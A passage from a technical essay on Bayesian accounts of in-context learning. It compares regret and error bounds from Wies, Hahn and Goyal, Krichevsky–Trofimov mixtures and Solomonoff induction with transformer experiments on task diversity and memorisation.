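- The KL divergence between the right task and each rival is more than 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)) per example.

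The trained model must also come close to the true mixture after every possible sequence, however rare. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic, and Li and Teng's bad case shows why, because it has a rare opening.

To make a rival less than ε times as probable as the right task, the number of examples k must exceed both

16 · ln(1/δ) · ( T · log(1/c₂) / KL )²

and

2 log(1/ε) / ( KL − 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)) )

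where T is the length of an example in tokens. The first quantity protects against unlucky examples. The second measures how fast the evidence builds up once it exceeds the margin.

With 50,000 tokens, the margin is at least 125 bits per example, even if c₁ is 1. Examples of 50 tokens with 5 bits of evidence per token would meet it, but the first formula would then require about 470 examples to rule out a single rival with 95% confidence. The result shows that a finite prompt is enough, but it doesn't explain learning from five or ten examples.

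The margin also excludes some ordinary tasks. When two tasks share their inputs and differ only in a one-token label, the divergence between them is below log(1/c₂), which is at most an eighth of the margin. Wies and colleagues' main theorem states the margin without the factor of eight, although its proof relies on that factor. These tasks would fall short of the smaller margin too, even with correct labels in the prompt.

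The limit on dependence between paragraphs is also strict. One answer's probability can't exceed another's by more than 1, so 4(1 − c₁²) can't be more than 1, and c₁ must be at least 0.87. A paragraph may then change the probability of any following paragraph by no more than about 15%. Wies and colleagues consider it reasonable that consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent, but a character's name in one paragraph can make the same name many times more likely in the next. Defining a separate task for each set of characters would make paragraphs more independent given the task, but it would also fill the class with tasks too similar to meet the KL margin.

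The theory's guarantee still holds under random changes to the labels in the prompt, because the inputs can be enough to identify the task. This fits Min and colleagues' results with random labels. Wies and colleagues add that labels should matter when tasks differ mainly in their labels.

### Building repetition into the class

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) avoids the mismatch by including repetition in the hypothesis class, so that at least one hypothesis generates the whole prompt. Its documents come from a grammar that combines operations into a tree and then turns the tree into text. The tree can pass an object such as "France" from one branch to another, and it can apply the same branch to a series of objects. For example, a list of countries with their capitals comes from one operation, "name a country and its capital",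 under a node that repeats it.

A tree's prior weight depends on its size. With D nodes, it has a probability of at least e^(−ρD), where ρ is a constant of the grammar. Hahn and Goyal consider an ideal predictor for this distribution and give it a prompt with no examples, then one example, and so on up to n − 1. Averaged over random sequences of distinct inputs, its total number of wrong answers is at most a constant times

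Rₙ + D(task)

D(task) is the number of nodes in the task's description, and Rₙ measures how much repeating the task n times adds to that description. In the paper's example, finding a capital takes two nodes, and a suitable loop operation makes Rₙ equal to 1.

The bound follows from the same reasoning as dominance. Suppose each node takes 5 bits to encode, so three nodes take 15. The mixture's expected extra loss against the process that generated the prompt is then at most 15 bits. Whenever the mixture's top answer is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that answer is at least one bit. On average, the mixture therefore gives no more than about 15 wrong answers, however long the prompt. The actual theorem has further constants that depend on the grammar, the separator and the average document length.

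The bound requires no margin between tasks and does not depend on the number of tasks. The grammar can generate infinitely many trees, and the bound is larger for a task only if its description is longer. If the grammar allows two familiar operations to combine, the combination has positive prior weight even if it never occurred in the training text, so an exact mixture can learn it from a prompt. Solomonoff's theory has the same form, with computer programs in place of trees.

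The guarantee depends on the grammar being able to repeat an operation without much added complexity. A plain context-free grammar cannot apply one operation to a series of different objects in the way the theorem requires, so Rₙ is infinite for more than one example and the guarantee no longer holds. Hahn and Goyal argue that natural language has suitable constructions, such as lists and gapping, which leaves out a repeated verb ("Anna plays the violin, Ben the cello"). The existence of such constructions seems a more plausible assumption about language than a gap of 125 bits between tasks.

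Hahn and Goyal also trained transformers on text with this kind of structure. As the theory predicts, tasks with longer descriptions were harder to learn from a prompt, while having more objects did not make learning harder. The networks could combine skills that had never appeared together in training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between recognising a skill already learned in training and learning a new one. It lists Hahn and Goyal's theory under both, and the theory of Xie and colleagues under recognition only.

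### Tasks that shade into one another

The theories that require a margin are the ones in which the prompt departs from every member of the class:

| Theory | Where the prompt comes from | Separation required per example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Examples of one concept with artificial joins | More than the start and delimiter errors | Lowest possible error rate in the limit |
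| Wies and colleagues | Independent examples joined by line breaks | More than 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)) | Near-lowest error rate after finitely many examples |
| Zhang and colleagues, wrong outputs | Examples with altered outputs | More than 2 log(1/c₀) | Error term shrinks exponentially in √t |
| Zhang and colleagues, correct outputs | A concept in the class | None | Regret of at most log(1/w)/t per output |
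| Jeon and colleagues | The mixture itself | None | Extra loss of at most log(N)/τ per token |
| Hahn and Goyal | A repetition that the grammar can express | None | Number of wrong answers limited by description length |

Natural tasks seldom have clear gaps between them. Deciding whether a review is positive is close to deciding whether the reviewer would recommend the film, which is close to deciding whether the reader would enjoy it. For any fixed margin, a rich enough class will contain a task closer than that to the true one. Merging similar tasks doesn't solve the problem. If twenty tasks form a row and each is 5 bits per example from its neighbours, any division of the row will separate two tasks that are only 5 bits per example apart.

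Taken literally, the margins are implausible for language, and the one in Wies and colleagues' theory is the least plausible. But the proofs require larger margins than necessary, because they assume that the mismatch favours every rival by the largest possible amount. The margin needed against a particular rival depends on how much the mismatch favours that rival over the right task. For example, two tasks might have the same reviews as inputs, one with the usual labels and the other with the labels reversed. If the labels follow the rule 90% of the time, each example carries about 2.5 bits of evidence, far less than the vocabulary-dependent margins in the table. But if the joins are equally improbable under both tasks, their effect cancels, and ten examples typically give odds of about 40 million to one for the right task.

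A more plausible condition would compare the evidence against each rival task with that rival's own advantage at the joins, meaning how much more probable it makes them than the true task does. Similar tasks probably occur in similar kinds of documents, so the joins should be about equally improbable under each. As two tasks become more alike, both the evidence and the advantage would shrink. Whether the evidence still exceeds the advantage is an empirical question that none of the theories in the table settles.

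The rival tasks most likely to cause errors are those that predict the prompt's format much better than the right task does but give different answers, like the lists of comments in the film example. Longer examples would help, as would training text with more lists of worked examples, because the joins between examples would then be more probable under the right task. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on text in a prompt format improved performance. This supports the point about training text only indirectly, because the improvement was on prompts without examples, which have no such joins.

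## Task families with continuous parameters

Tasks that shade into one another are easiest to describe with numbers that vary continuously. A coin's chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, and a straight-line rule can have any slope. A *parametric family* is a class of this kind, with one member for each setting of d real numbers, its parameters. There are too many settings for each to have a positive weight, so the prior spreads its weight as a density w(θ), and the mixture becomes an integral:

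ξ(x) = ∫ w(θ) · ν_θ(x) dθ

The bound log(1/w) is useless for continuous parameters. A uniform density over a coin's bias, for example, gives a bias of exactly 0.5 zero weight, which makes the bound infinite. Hutter points out that the bound still applies if we admit only parameter values that a program can compute, because these are countable and can each have positive weight. Statisticians usually keep the whole range and modify the bound instead.

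### Counting the weight near the truth

The proof of dominance keeps one term of a sum and drops the rest. If the mixture is an integral instead, the proof can keep a small range of parameter values around the true one, because nearby values give almost the same forecasts.

Suppose the coin is fair, the density is uniform and there are 1,000 tosses. The biases from 0.48 to 0.52 hold 4% of the prior weight, which contributes log(1/0.04), or about 4.6 bits, to the bound on the mixture's regret. Forecasting with a bias from this range instead of the true one adds at most 1.2 bits of expected log loss over the whole run. The mixture's expected regret against the fair coin is therefore at most 5.8 bits.

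With 4,000 tosses, the second term could reach 4.6 bits, because the loss from a small error in the bias grows with the number of tosses. Halving the range to 0.49–0.51 brings it back to 1.2 bits, but the narrower range holds half as much weight, which adds exactly one bit to the first term. Quadrupling the number of tosses therefore adds one bit to the total.

In general, the range has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With d parameters it shrinks in d directions, so the weight inside it falls as n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) · log n. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, proved that the expected regret against the true source is (d/2) · log n plus a constant. Hutter spells out a version of the bound:

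expected regret ≤ (d/2) · log(n/2π) + log(1/w(θ₀)) + ½ · log det J(θ₀) + a term that vanishes as n grows

Here θ₀ is the true parameter and w(θ₀) is the prior density there. J is the *Fisher information*, a matrix that measures how fast the data rule out values close to θ₀. For a coin it is the single number 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. With a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses, the bound is about 4.7 bits for the fair coin and 7.0 bits for the biased one, because the tosses determine the second coin's bias more precisely.

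The theorem needs three regularity conditions:

- The probabilities are twice continuously differentiable in the parameters at θ₀.
- The prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀. If it is zero all around θ₀, there is no nearby weight to count.
- The Fisher information, averaged over the observations, has an inverse that stays bounded as n grows and varies continuously near θ₀. This fails if, for example, two parameters affect the data only through their sum. The term (d/2) · log n would then count one parameter too many.

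Clarke and Barron assumed independent observations, so their result does not apply to text. In *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) obtained a comparable result for sources that have memory and change over time, under mild technical assumptions.

Much of this theory developed in data compression, because a total log loss of L bits yields a code for the sequence of at most L + 2 bits. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen's 1984 and 1996 papers, both cited in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022), belong to that tradition.

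### A coin of unknown bias

The best-known mixture for a coin of unknown bias is the Krichevsky-Trofimov mixture. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) defines it as a mixture over every bias θ between 0 and 1, weighted by the density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). This density is lowest at one half and rises steeply towards 0 and 1.

Nobody has to compute the integral to use the mixture. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is

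(h + ½) / (n + 1)

which *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) calls the "add-1/2" estimator. (Laplace's rule, which comes from a uniform density, adds 1 to each count instead of ½.) On heads, heads, tails, heads, the sequence used earlier for a mixture of two coins, it gives:

| Toss | Probability of heads beforehand | Outcome | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | heads | 1.000 |
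| 2 | 0.750 | heads | 0.415 |
| 3 | 0.833 | tails | 2.585 |
| 4 | 0.625 | heads | 0.678 |
| Total | | | 4.678 |

The bias that fits these tosses best is 3/4, with a loss of 3.245 bits, so the regret is about 1.4 bits. The two-coin mixture had a regret of only 0.85 bits, because it contained just two biases and one of them happened to be 3/4.

The regret on any sequence of n tosses is at most

½ · log n + 1

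This is the two-symbol case of a bound in *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008). It holds against whichever bias fits the sequence best in hindsight, even if no coin produced the sequence. For 1,000 tosses the bound is about 6 bits. A sharper formula in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) gives 5.8 bits, and a run of 1,000 heads reaches exactly that.

Laplace's rule has a regret of about 10 bits on the same run. On 500 heads and 500 tails it does slightly better than the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, with 4.7 bits against 5.3. Changing the density therefore lowers regret for some biases and raises it for others. The Krichevsky–Trofimov density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, and Hutter shows that this choice makes his bound the same for every parameter value, which minimises the worst case. For 1,000 tosses, his bound is 5.3 bits for both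 the fair coin and the 1% coin.

As *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) explains, Krichevsky proved that for every predictor there is some bias on which its expected regret is at least ½ · log n plus a constant, so no method can avoid logarithmic regret on every bias.

### A cost that keeps growing

A finite class has a fixed limit on regret, while the limit for a parametric family rises with the length of the sequence:

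| Class | 100 symbols | 1,000 symbols | 1,000,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, equal weights | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A million concepts, equal weights | 20 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| All coins (Krichevsky–Trofimov) | 4.3 bits | 6.0 bits | 11.0 bits |

Total regret grows slowly enough that forecasts still improve. Regret per toss is at most 0.006 bits over 1,000 tosses and 0.000011 bits over a million. With the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, the upper bound on the expected number of tosses on which the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 also rises slowly, from about 210 in the first thousand tosses to about 380 in the first million. For the two coins, this bound was 35 for any number of tosses.

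A continuous class therefore does not always lead to more extra loss than a finite one. The limit on extra loss for a coin of unknown bias would take about 250 billion tosses to reach the 20 bits for a million concepts. The extra loss is large when a family has many parameters. In GINC, for example, the table of transition probabilities among ten properties has 90 free entries. Even if each token revealed its property, the leading term in the extra loss from learning an arbitrary table of this size would be 45 · log n, or about 420 bits over a prompt of 640 tokens, compared with 2.3 bits for choosing among the five training concepts. The formula is only approximate at that length, but the gap is large enough to explain why learning a new concept from a prompt would be much slower than recognising an old one.

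### Pretraining on a finite pool of regression tasks

A network is trained on finitely many tasks, even if they come from a continuous family. It could learn to predict with a prior over those tasks or with a prior over the whole family. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem in which both predictors have exact formulas.

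Each task was a list w of eight hidden numbers. Each input x was eight numbers drawn at random, and its output y was w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈ plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A prompt contained up to 16 input–output pairs from one task, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of M tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on those tasks, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They trained their main network, which had 8 layers, on 128 million sequences. This comes to two million sequences per task for a pool of 64, and about 3,900 for a pool of 32,768.

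The best predictor for the pool is a finite mixture with equal prior weights. Its estimate of w is the weighted average

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ · w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −(total squared error of task i on the examples) / 2σ² )

At this noise level, each extra unit of squared error divides a task's weight by about 7.4. For the whole continuous family, the best predictor is *ridge regression*, an ordinary least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero:

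ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix.

On a new task, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 8.25. Ridge regression with 15 examples gets below 0.6, close to the unavoidable 0.25 from noise. If the pool contains a single task, the pool estimator gives that task's answer regardless of the examples, and its average error is 16.25, worse than predicting zero. A larger pool is more likely to contain a task close to the new one, but because the tasks vary in eight dimensions, the pool must be very large to make a close match likely.

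On tasks from the pool, the pool estimator is the best possible, and its advantage is substantial even for large pools. Under the normal prior, 16 examples carry about 22 bits of information about the task on average. By the formula of Jeon and colleagues, this is also the extra log loss of a predictor that starts from that prior. With a pool of 32,768 tasks, the extra loss is at most 15 bits. By using the pool, a network that matched its training distribution exactly would lower its log loss by at least 7 bits per prompt.

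With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the networks' error closely tracked that of the pool estimator, and they did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the pool estimator on new tasks, but their training loss was higher than the lowest possible.

More training on the same pool had opposite effects depending on its size:

| Network | Pool size at which the effect of more training reverses |
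|---|---|
| 8 layers | Between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks |
| 4 layers, half the width | About 2,900 tasks |

More sequences per task brought the network closer to the pool estimator below the threshold but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the pool stayed the same. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of training steps. For the smaller network, the threshold did not move with eight times as much data, which counts against the simple explanation that the network had not had time to memorise.

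They also tested tasks halfway between two members of the pool. With 32 tasks in the pool, the network did no better than the pool estimator on these. With 1,024 it did better than the pool estimator but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

A network might store only an approximate version of the tasks in its training pool. To test this, Raventós and colleagues compared the network with a predictor that replaces each task in the pool with a small cloud of similar tasks. They chose the cloud's size to give the predictor its best results on new tasks. When the pool held 8,192 or more tasks, the network still did better, so an approximate memory of the pool is not enough to explain its success.

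The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the number of dimensions went from 8 to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The network seems to have learned the rule the tasks share, so that it doesn't need a stored task similar to each new one.

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution. The label is correct relative to the pool, but ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a different prior. A more useful way to describe the trained network is by its *effective prior*, the weights over tasks that would make a Bayesian mixture predict as the network does. This prior covers only the pool when the pool is small, but when the pool is large it is close to the normal distribution from which the pool was drawn,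 even though the network was trained only on tasks from the pool.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied why a network would settle for a higher training loss. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, they call the predictor with a prior over the training tasks alone *memorising* and the one with the wider prior *generalising*. They trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in three settings:

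| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing balls from an urn | Averages over the urns seen in training | Counts each type of ball and adds 1 |
| Linear regression | Averages over the tasks in the pool | Ridge regression |
| Labelling noisy items | Recalls the labels of items seen in training | Copies the labels of similar items in the prompt |

With only two types of ball, the generalising predictor for urns is Laplace's rule.

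In all three settings, increasing the number of tasks shifted the transformers from the memorising predictor to the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they came close to the generalising predictor early in training and later moved to the memorising one. A network could thus learn to handle new tasks and then lose that ability with further training.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors, and the weights as posterior weights that training updates. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

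η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK_β

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK_β is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code together with any data it needs and took the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor needs a table of all its tasks, so its file grows with the number of tasks, while ridge regression always takes the same few lines of code. ΔK_β is the difference between the two file sizes after each is raised to a fitted power β. The penalty's form comes from Solomonoff's prior, which would set β to 1.

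Early in training N is small, the penalty dominates, and the network generalises. Evidence for the memorising predictor builds up with every step and eventually outweighs the penalty. The crossover comes when η is zero, at

N* = ( ΔK_β / (γ · ΔL) )^(1/(1−α))

The constant α accounts for networks learning less from each step as training goes on. It makes the exponent greater than 1, so the crossover time grows faster than the ratio in brackets. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple the time. Adding tasks increases the penalty. It also shrinks ΔL, because a dense pool of tasks gives almost the same forecasts as the continuous family. The urn experiments matched the prediction that the crossover time grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps on pools of up to 128 urns, 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million on 512.

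With only three fitted constants (α, β and γ), the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs in regression. In the labelling task, its predictions matched the transformers' 92% of the time. Wider networks memorised more, which was reflected in a smaller fitted β.

The complexity measure is the weakest part of the account. A short program can be hard for a transformer to learn, and in three versions of the labelling task the formula worked only after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped moving towards memorisation earlier than the formula implies. The good fits are stronger evidence for a trade-off than for this way of measuring complexity.

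### Whether memorisation always wins in the end

The two groups disagree about the effect of very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, further training only brought their networks closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues argue for also measuring the distance to the memorising predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but approached the memorising one faster. They expect every network to end up closer to the memorising predictor than to ridge regression, although this may take an extremely long time for large pools of tasks.

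Their measurements do not settle the question, because 512 tasks is far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found, and the networks and training schedules also differed. In the formula, the crossover time can approach infinity as the two predictors become more alike.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results, with two thresholds in the number of tasks instead of one. Above the first, the circuit for generalising forms before the network memorises the tasks, because memorising takes longer with more tasks while the circuit forms in about the same time. The second threshold probably comes from a limit on how many distinct tasks a network can store and retrieve. Between the two, generalisation would come first and then fade. Above the second, it would last because the network could not store all the tasks.

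Raventós and colleagues also found that making their smaller network deeper or wider raised its threshold, which is consistent with a capacity limit. Widening their larger network had no effect, so something other than capacity seems to set the threshold once a network is large enough.

The speed argument has a simple mathematical form in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026). In its model, each document comes from one of D topics, and each topic is a distribution over K types of token. A network that specialises in the training topics has to learn about D · K numbers. After N documents of T tokens each, its excess loss per token is about

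DK / (2NT)

This is the same parametric bound, applied to training instead of to a prompt. With d parameters and n observations, a total excess log loss of (d/2) · ln n nats grows by about d/(2n) with each observation. Here d is DK and n is NT.

The general solution uses the token counts in the prompt, and its K² parameters do not depend on the number of topics. With K = 100 types of token and D = 1,000 topics, it has 10,000 parameters to learn and the specialised solution has 100,000. How informative the prompt is about the next token also affects how quickly each solution is learned, so the threshold isn't exactly at D = K. Above the threshold, the general solution appears first. It lasts longer when there are more topics, but the specialised solution eventually replaces it.

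Other solvable models from 2026 show the same effect of diversity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training on 10 tasks and falls steadily during training on 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the number of training prompts at 1.2 million and increased the number of tasks from 24 to 192, which narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. The gap narrowed partly because a learner with fixed features did worse on familiar tasks, while a learner that could adapt its features mainly improved on new ones. The loss of accuracy on familiar tasks that Raventós and colleagues saw in their transformers may therefore depend on the kind of learner.

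### Between a list and a continuum

Natural tasks probably lie somewhere between a discrete list and an even spread. Lin (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Synthetic and Controllable Datasets*, studied a prior made of several clusters, each a normal distribution around a typical task. The examples in a prompt shift weight between clusters and move the estimate within each cluster away from its centre. The total excess log loss has two corresponding parts, log(1/w) for a cluster of weight w and roughly (d/2) · log n for learning its d parameters from n examples.

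The first part can be complete after a few examples, while the second keeps growing. A model can therefore recognize a familiar task early in a prompt and learn its unfamiliar details later. Lin found a similar pattern in GPT-4 with examples that put an unfamiliar symbol between two numbers and gave an answer one larger than their sum. Measured against ordinary addition, the model's error rate fell with the first two examples and rose with more. A prior restricted to ordinary addition could not have produced the later rise, though this is only one artificial task on an older model.

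In these experiments, a network's hypothesis class depends on the number of training tasks, the length of training and the size of the network, so even a complete list of the tasks is not enough to determine it. Ordinary text has no such list, and Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Researchers can still compare a language model's answers on familiar and altered versions of a task, and test whether more examples move its answers away from the familiar version.

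## Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

A mixture over coins can learn any bias, but it will never learn that heads and tails alternate. Every restricted class leaves out some patterns, and whoever chooses the class has to decide which. Solomonoff avoided this decision by including every source that a computer program can simulate.

### Every computable source

A source is *computable* if a program can calculate the probability of any finite sequence to any desired accuracy. Examples include a coin with a bias of 1/4, a hidden Markov model with known transition probabilities, a trained transformer, and a source that always produces the digits of π. Every program is a finite string of bits, so there are only countably many computable sources, and a mixture can give each of them positive weight.

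The weight of a source depends on the length of its shortest program on a *reference machine*, a fixed universal Turing machine, which can run any program. This length in bits is the *Kolmogorov complexity* K(ν), and the weight is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

A source that takes 100 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 110.

The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, starts with a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). The sequence can start with at most one valid program, so the probabilities for all valid programs add up to at most 1.

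With these weights, the penalty log(1/w(μ)) is K(μ). Hutter shows that a different computable prior w′ can improve on this by at most about K(w′) bits, the length of its own program. For example, a prior that puts half its weight on one source with a 1,000-bit description lowers that source's penalty from 1,000 bits to one, but the prior's program must then include the source's description, which takes about 1,000 bits. Switching to another reference machine changes every K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines.

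### Random bits as a program

The same predictor also comes from feeding random bits to a computer. The machine reads its input from left to right and writes its output one symbol at a time, without ever erasing any. Each input bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every input p that makes the machine write x, counting each only up to the last bit the machine needs.

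If the random bits went straight to the output, every continuation would be equally likely and past data would be useless for prediction. A run of a million 1s would have probability 2^(−1,000,000). But if a program that prints 1s forever takes 50 bits, M gives the run a probability of at least 2^(−50).

M also covers random sources. A program for a fair coin copies the rest of its random input to the output, so those bits become the tosses. In general, the machine reads the description of a source, then uses later bits as that source's randomness. Hutter notes that M therefore equals the mixture with weights 2^(−K), up to a constant factor.

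Different weights over sources can produce the same mixture M. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, weights each source by the probability that random bits begin with any of its descriptions. These weights reproduce M exactly, but changing the machine can alter them by more than a constant factor, which cannot happen with 2^(−K). For a simpler example, take a class that contains two sources and a third that is their equal mixture. Weights of 1/3 on each source give the same predictions as weights of 1/2 on the first two alone. A network's forecasts therefore cannot fully determine its effective prior.

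### Programs that may stop

No program can list all the computable sources and nothing else, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Detecting these programs is a form of the halting problem, so no general method can do it. In 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin avoided this problem by including these programs in the class.

If a program may stop printing after x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. The difference is the probability that the output ends after x. A function with this property is a *semimeasure*.

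Levin's class contains the semimeasures that are *semi-computable*, meaning that a program can estimate each probability from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. To estimate M(x), the program runs the machine on all possible inputs in parallel, for longer and longer. Whenever an input of ℓ bits makes the machine write x, the program adds 2^(−ℓ) to its estimate and ignores longer inputs that begin with the same ℓ bits. The estimate never exceeds M(x) and converges to it, but there is no way to tell how far below M(x) it still is.

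A program can list all the members of this larger class, and M is one of them. The general bounds still hold because dominance only requires that no term in the sum is negative, and the step from log loss to squared error works as long as the true source μ is an ordinary probability distribution.

### An error bound for every computable source

For every computable source μ, after any number of symbols,

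total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2) · K(μ) + a constant

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the bound in this form. If a source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, ignoring the constant. For binary sequences of any length, the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by more than 0.1 is then below 35,000. The corresponding bound for a million equally weighted concepts was 690.

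When the source always produces the same sequence, such as the digits of π, the probabilities that M gives to wrong symbols also add up to at most about (ln 2) · K(μ). M's probability for the correct next symbol therefore approaches 1 on any computable sequence. M can also give high probability to a rule having no exceptions, which Laplace's rule cannot. After 100 heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1/2 that the next 100 tosses will all be heads, and about 1% that the next 10,000 will be. It gives zero probability to heads forever, however long the run so far. Under M, that probability approaches 1 as the run grows. Many few-shot tasks, such as reversing a word, have rules without exceptions.

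The bound limits only the total error, so individual forecasts can be odd. After a run of n heads, M's probability of tails is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it is higher when n has a short description, so M gives more probability to a change after exactly 2²⁰ heads than after a typical number of similar size. Hutter finds this strange but not absurd, and points out that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000.

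Another of Hutter's bounds is more useful for prompts. After a prompt x of n symbols, the expected error still to come is at most about

(ln 2) · ( K(μ | x) + K(n) )

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that can consult x. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows around a million errors. But once the picture has appeared, the program only has to repeat what it has seen, so few errors remain.

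### How M compares with any latent-concept mixture

Let ξ_L be any computable mixture over latent concepts, such as the one for GINC. A program can calculate its forecasts by averaging over the concepts, so the whole mixture is itself a single computable source. Dominance then gives, up to a constant factor,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ξ_L)) · ξ_L(x), for every sequence x

On any sequence, M's total log loss therefore exceeds that of ξ_L by at most about K(ξ_L) bits, even if no concept fits the sequence. It exceeds the loss of a single concept of weight w by at most about K(ξ_L) + log(1/w) bits, where K(ξ_L) bits describe the class and log(1/w) bits pick out the concept.

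There is no limit to how much more a finite mixture can lose than M. If every toss comes up heads, the mixture of two coins with biases of 1/4 and 3/4 loses at least 0.415 bits per toss. After 10,000 tosses it has lost more than 4,000 bits, while M's total loss never exceeds the length of a short program that prints heads forever.

How much this advantage is worth depends on the size of K(ξ_L). Hutter says that K is often quite small for standard mixtures but gives no figures for latent concepts, and no program can compute K in general. Rough arithmetic does give upper limits:

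| Mixture | Contents of the program | Approximate size | Loss from guessing uniformly on a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GINC concepts | Five transition matrices, shared tables and code | 10,000 bits | 3,600 bits for 640 tokens |
| Language model with 175 billion parameters | 16 bits per parameter | 2.8 trillion bits | 15,600 bits for 1,000 tokens |

Each GINC matrix has 90 free entries, so five matrices take about 4,500 bits at ten bits per entry. The rest of the estimate covers the entity transitions, the table of tokens and about 500 bytes of code. If a pseudorandom generator produced the matrices, the program could store a short seed instead of the entries.

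For web text, the trained model stands in for a mixture that nobody can write down. A program could also contain the compressed training text and the code that trains the model on it. With 300 billion tokens at 3 bits each, that program would still be about 0.9 trillion bits long.

A constant this large makes the guarantee useless on a short prompt. A uniform guess over 50,000 possible tokens loses only 15,600 bits on 1,000 tokens, so allowing an extra loss of up to a trillion bits is no restriction. If the language model saves 12 bits per token compared with a uniform guess, the inequality guarantees an improvement on uniform guessing only after about 75 billion tokens, a quarter of the training text. Even the smaller constant for GINC exceeds the loss from guessing uniformly on its longest prompts, but spread over GINC's ten million training tokens, that constant comes to only 0.001 bits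 per token.

These comparisons are unfair because ξ_L already reflects its training data, while M is not conditioned on any. Hutter suggests supplying background knowledge to the reference machine as an extra input. If that input is the training text, the program for ξ_L needs only the training code and a random seed, perhaps 24,000 bits for a compact script. This still exceeds the loss from guessing uniformly on a 1,000-token prompt, but it is less than a quarter of a bit per token over 100,000 tokens. Most of the trillion bits therefore come from M's lack of training data, not from its larger hypothesis class.

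### A coin with an uncomputable bias

M's class leaves out sources that no program can simulate. Hutter argues that this omission is harmless in practice, because finding such a source in nature would overturn the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that computers can simulate any physical process. Sterkenburg replies that the thesis is hard to evaluate.

The claim is false, for example, for a coin whose bias no program can compute. Most biases are of this kind, because there are uncountably many possible biases but only countably many programs. Such a coin has no weight in M, so the bound based on K(μ) does not apply.

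M predicts the coin well anyway. Its class contains the Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture, because the formula (h + ½)/(n + 1) makes a very short program. The regret of that mixture against any bias is at most ½ · log n + 1 over n tosses, so M's regret is at most about

½ · log n + 1 + K(Krichevsky–Trofimov)

If the formula takes 100 bits, the limit on M's regret over a million tosses is about 111 bits, or roughly 0.0001 bits per toss. The expected number of forecasts that are wrong by more than 0.1 is below about 3,900. M's regret can keep growing slowly here, whereas it has a fixed limit for a coin with a computable bias.

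Hutter shows more generally that if any computable predictor's expected regret per symbol shrinks to zero on a source, M's does too, even if the source is uncomputable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

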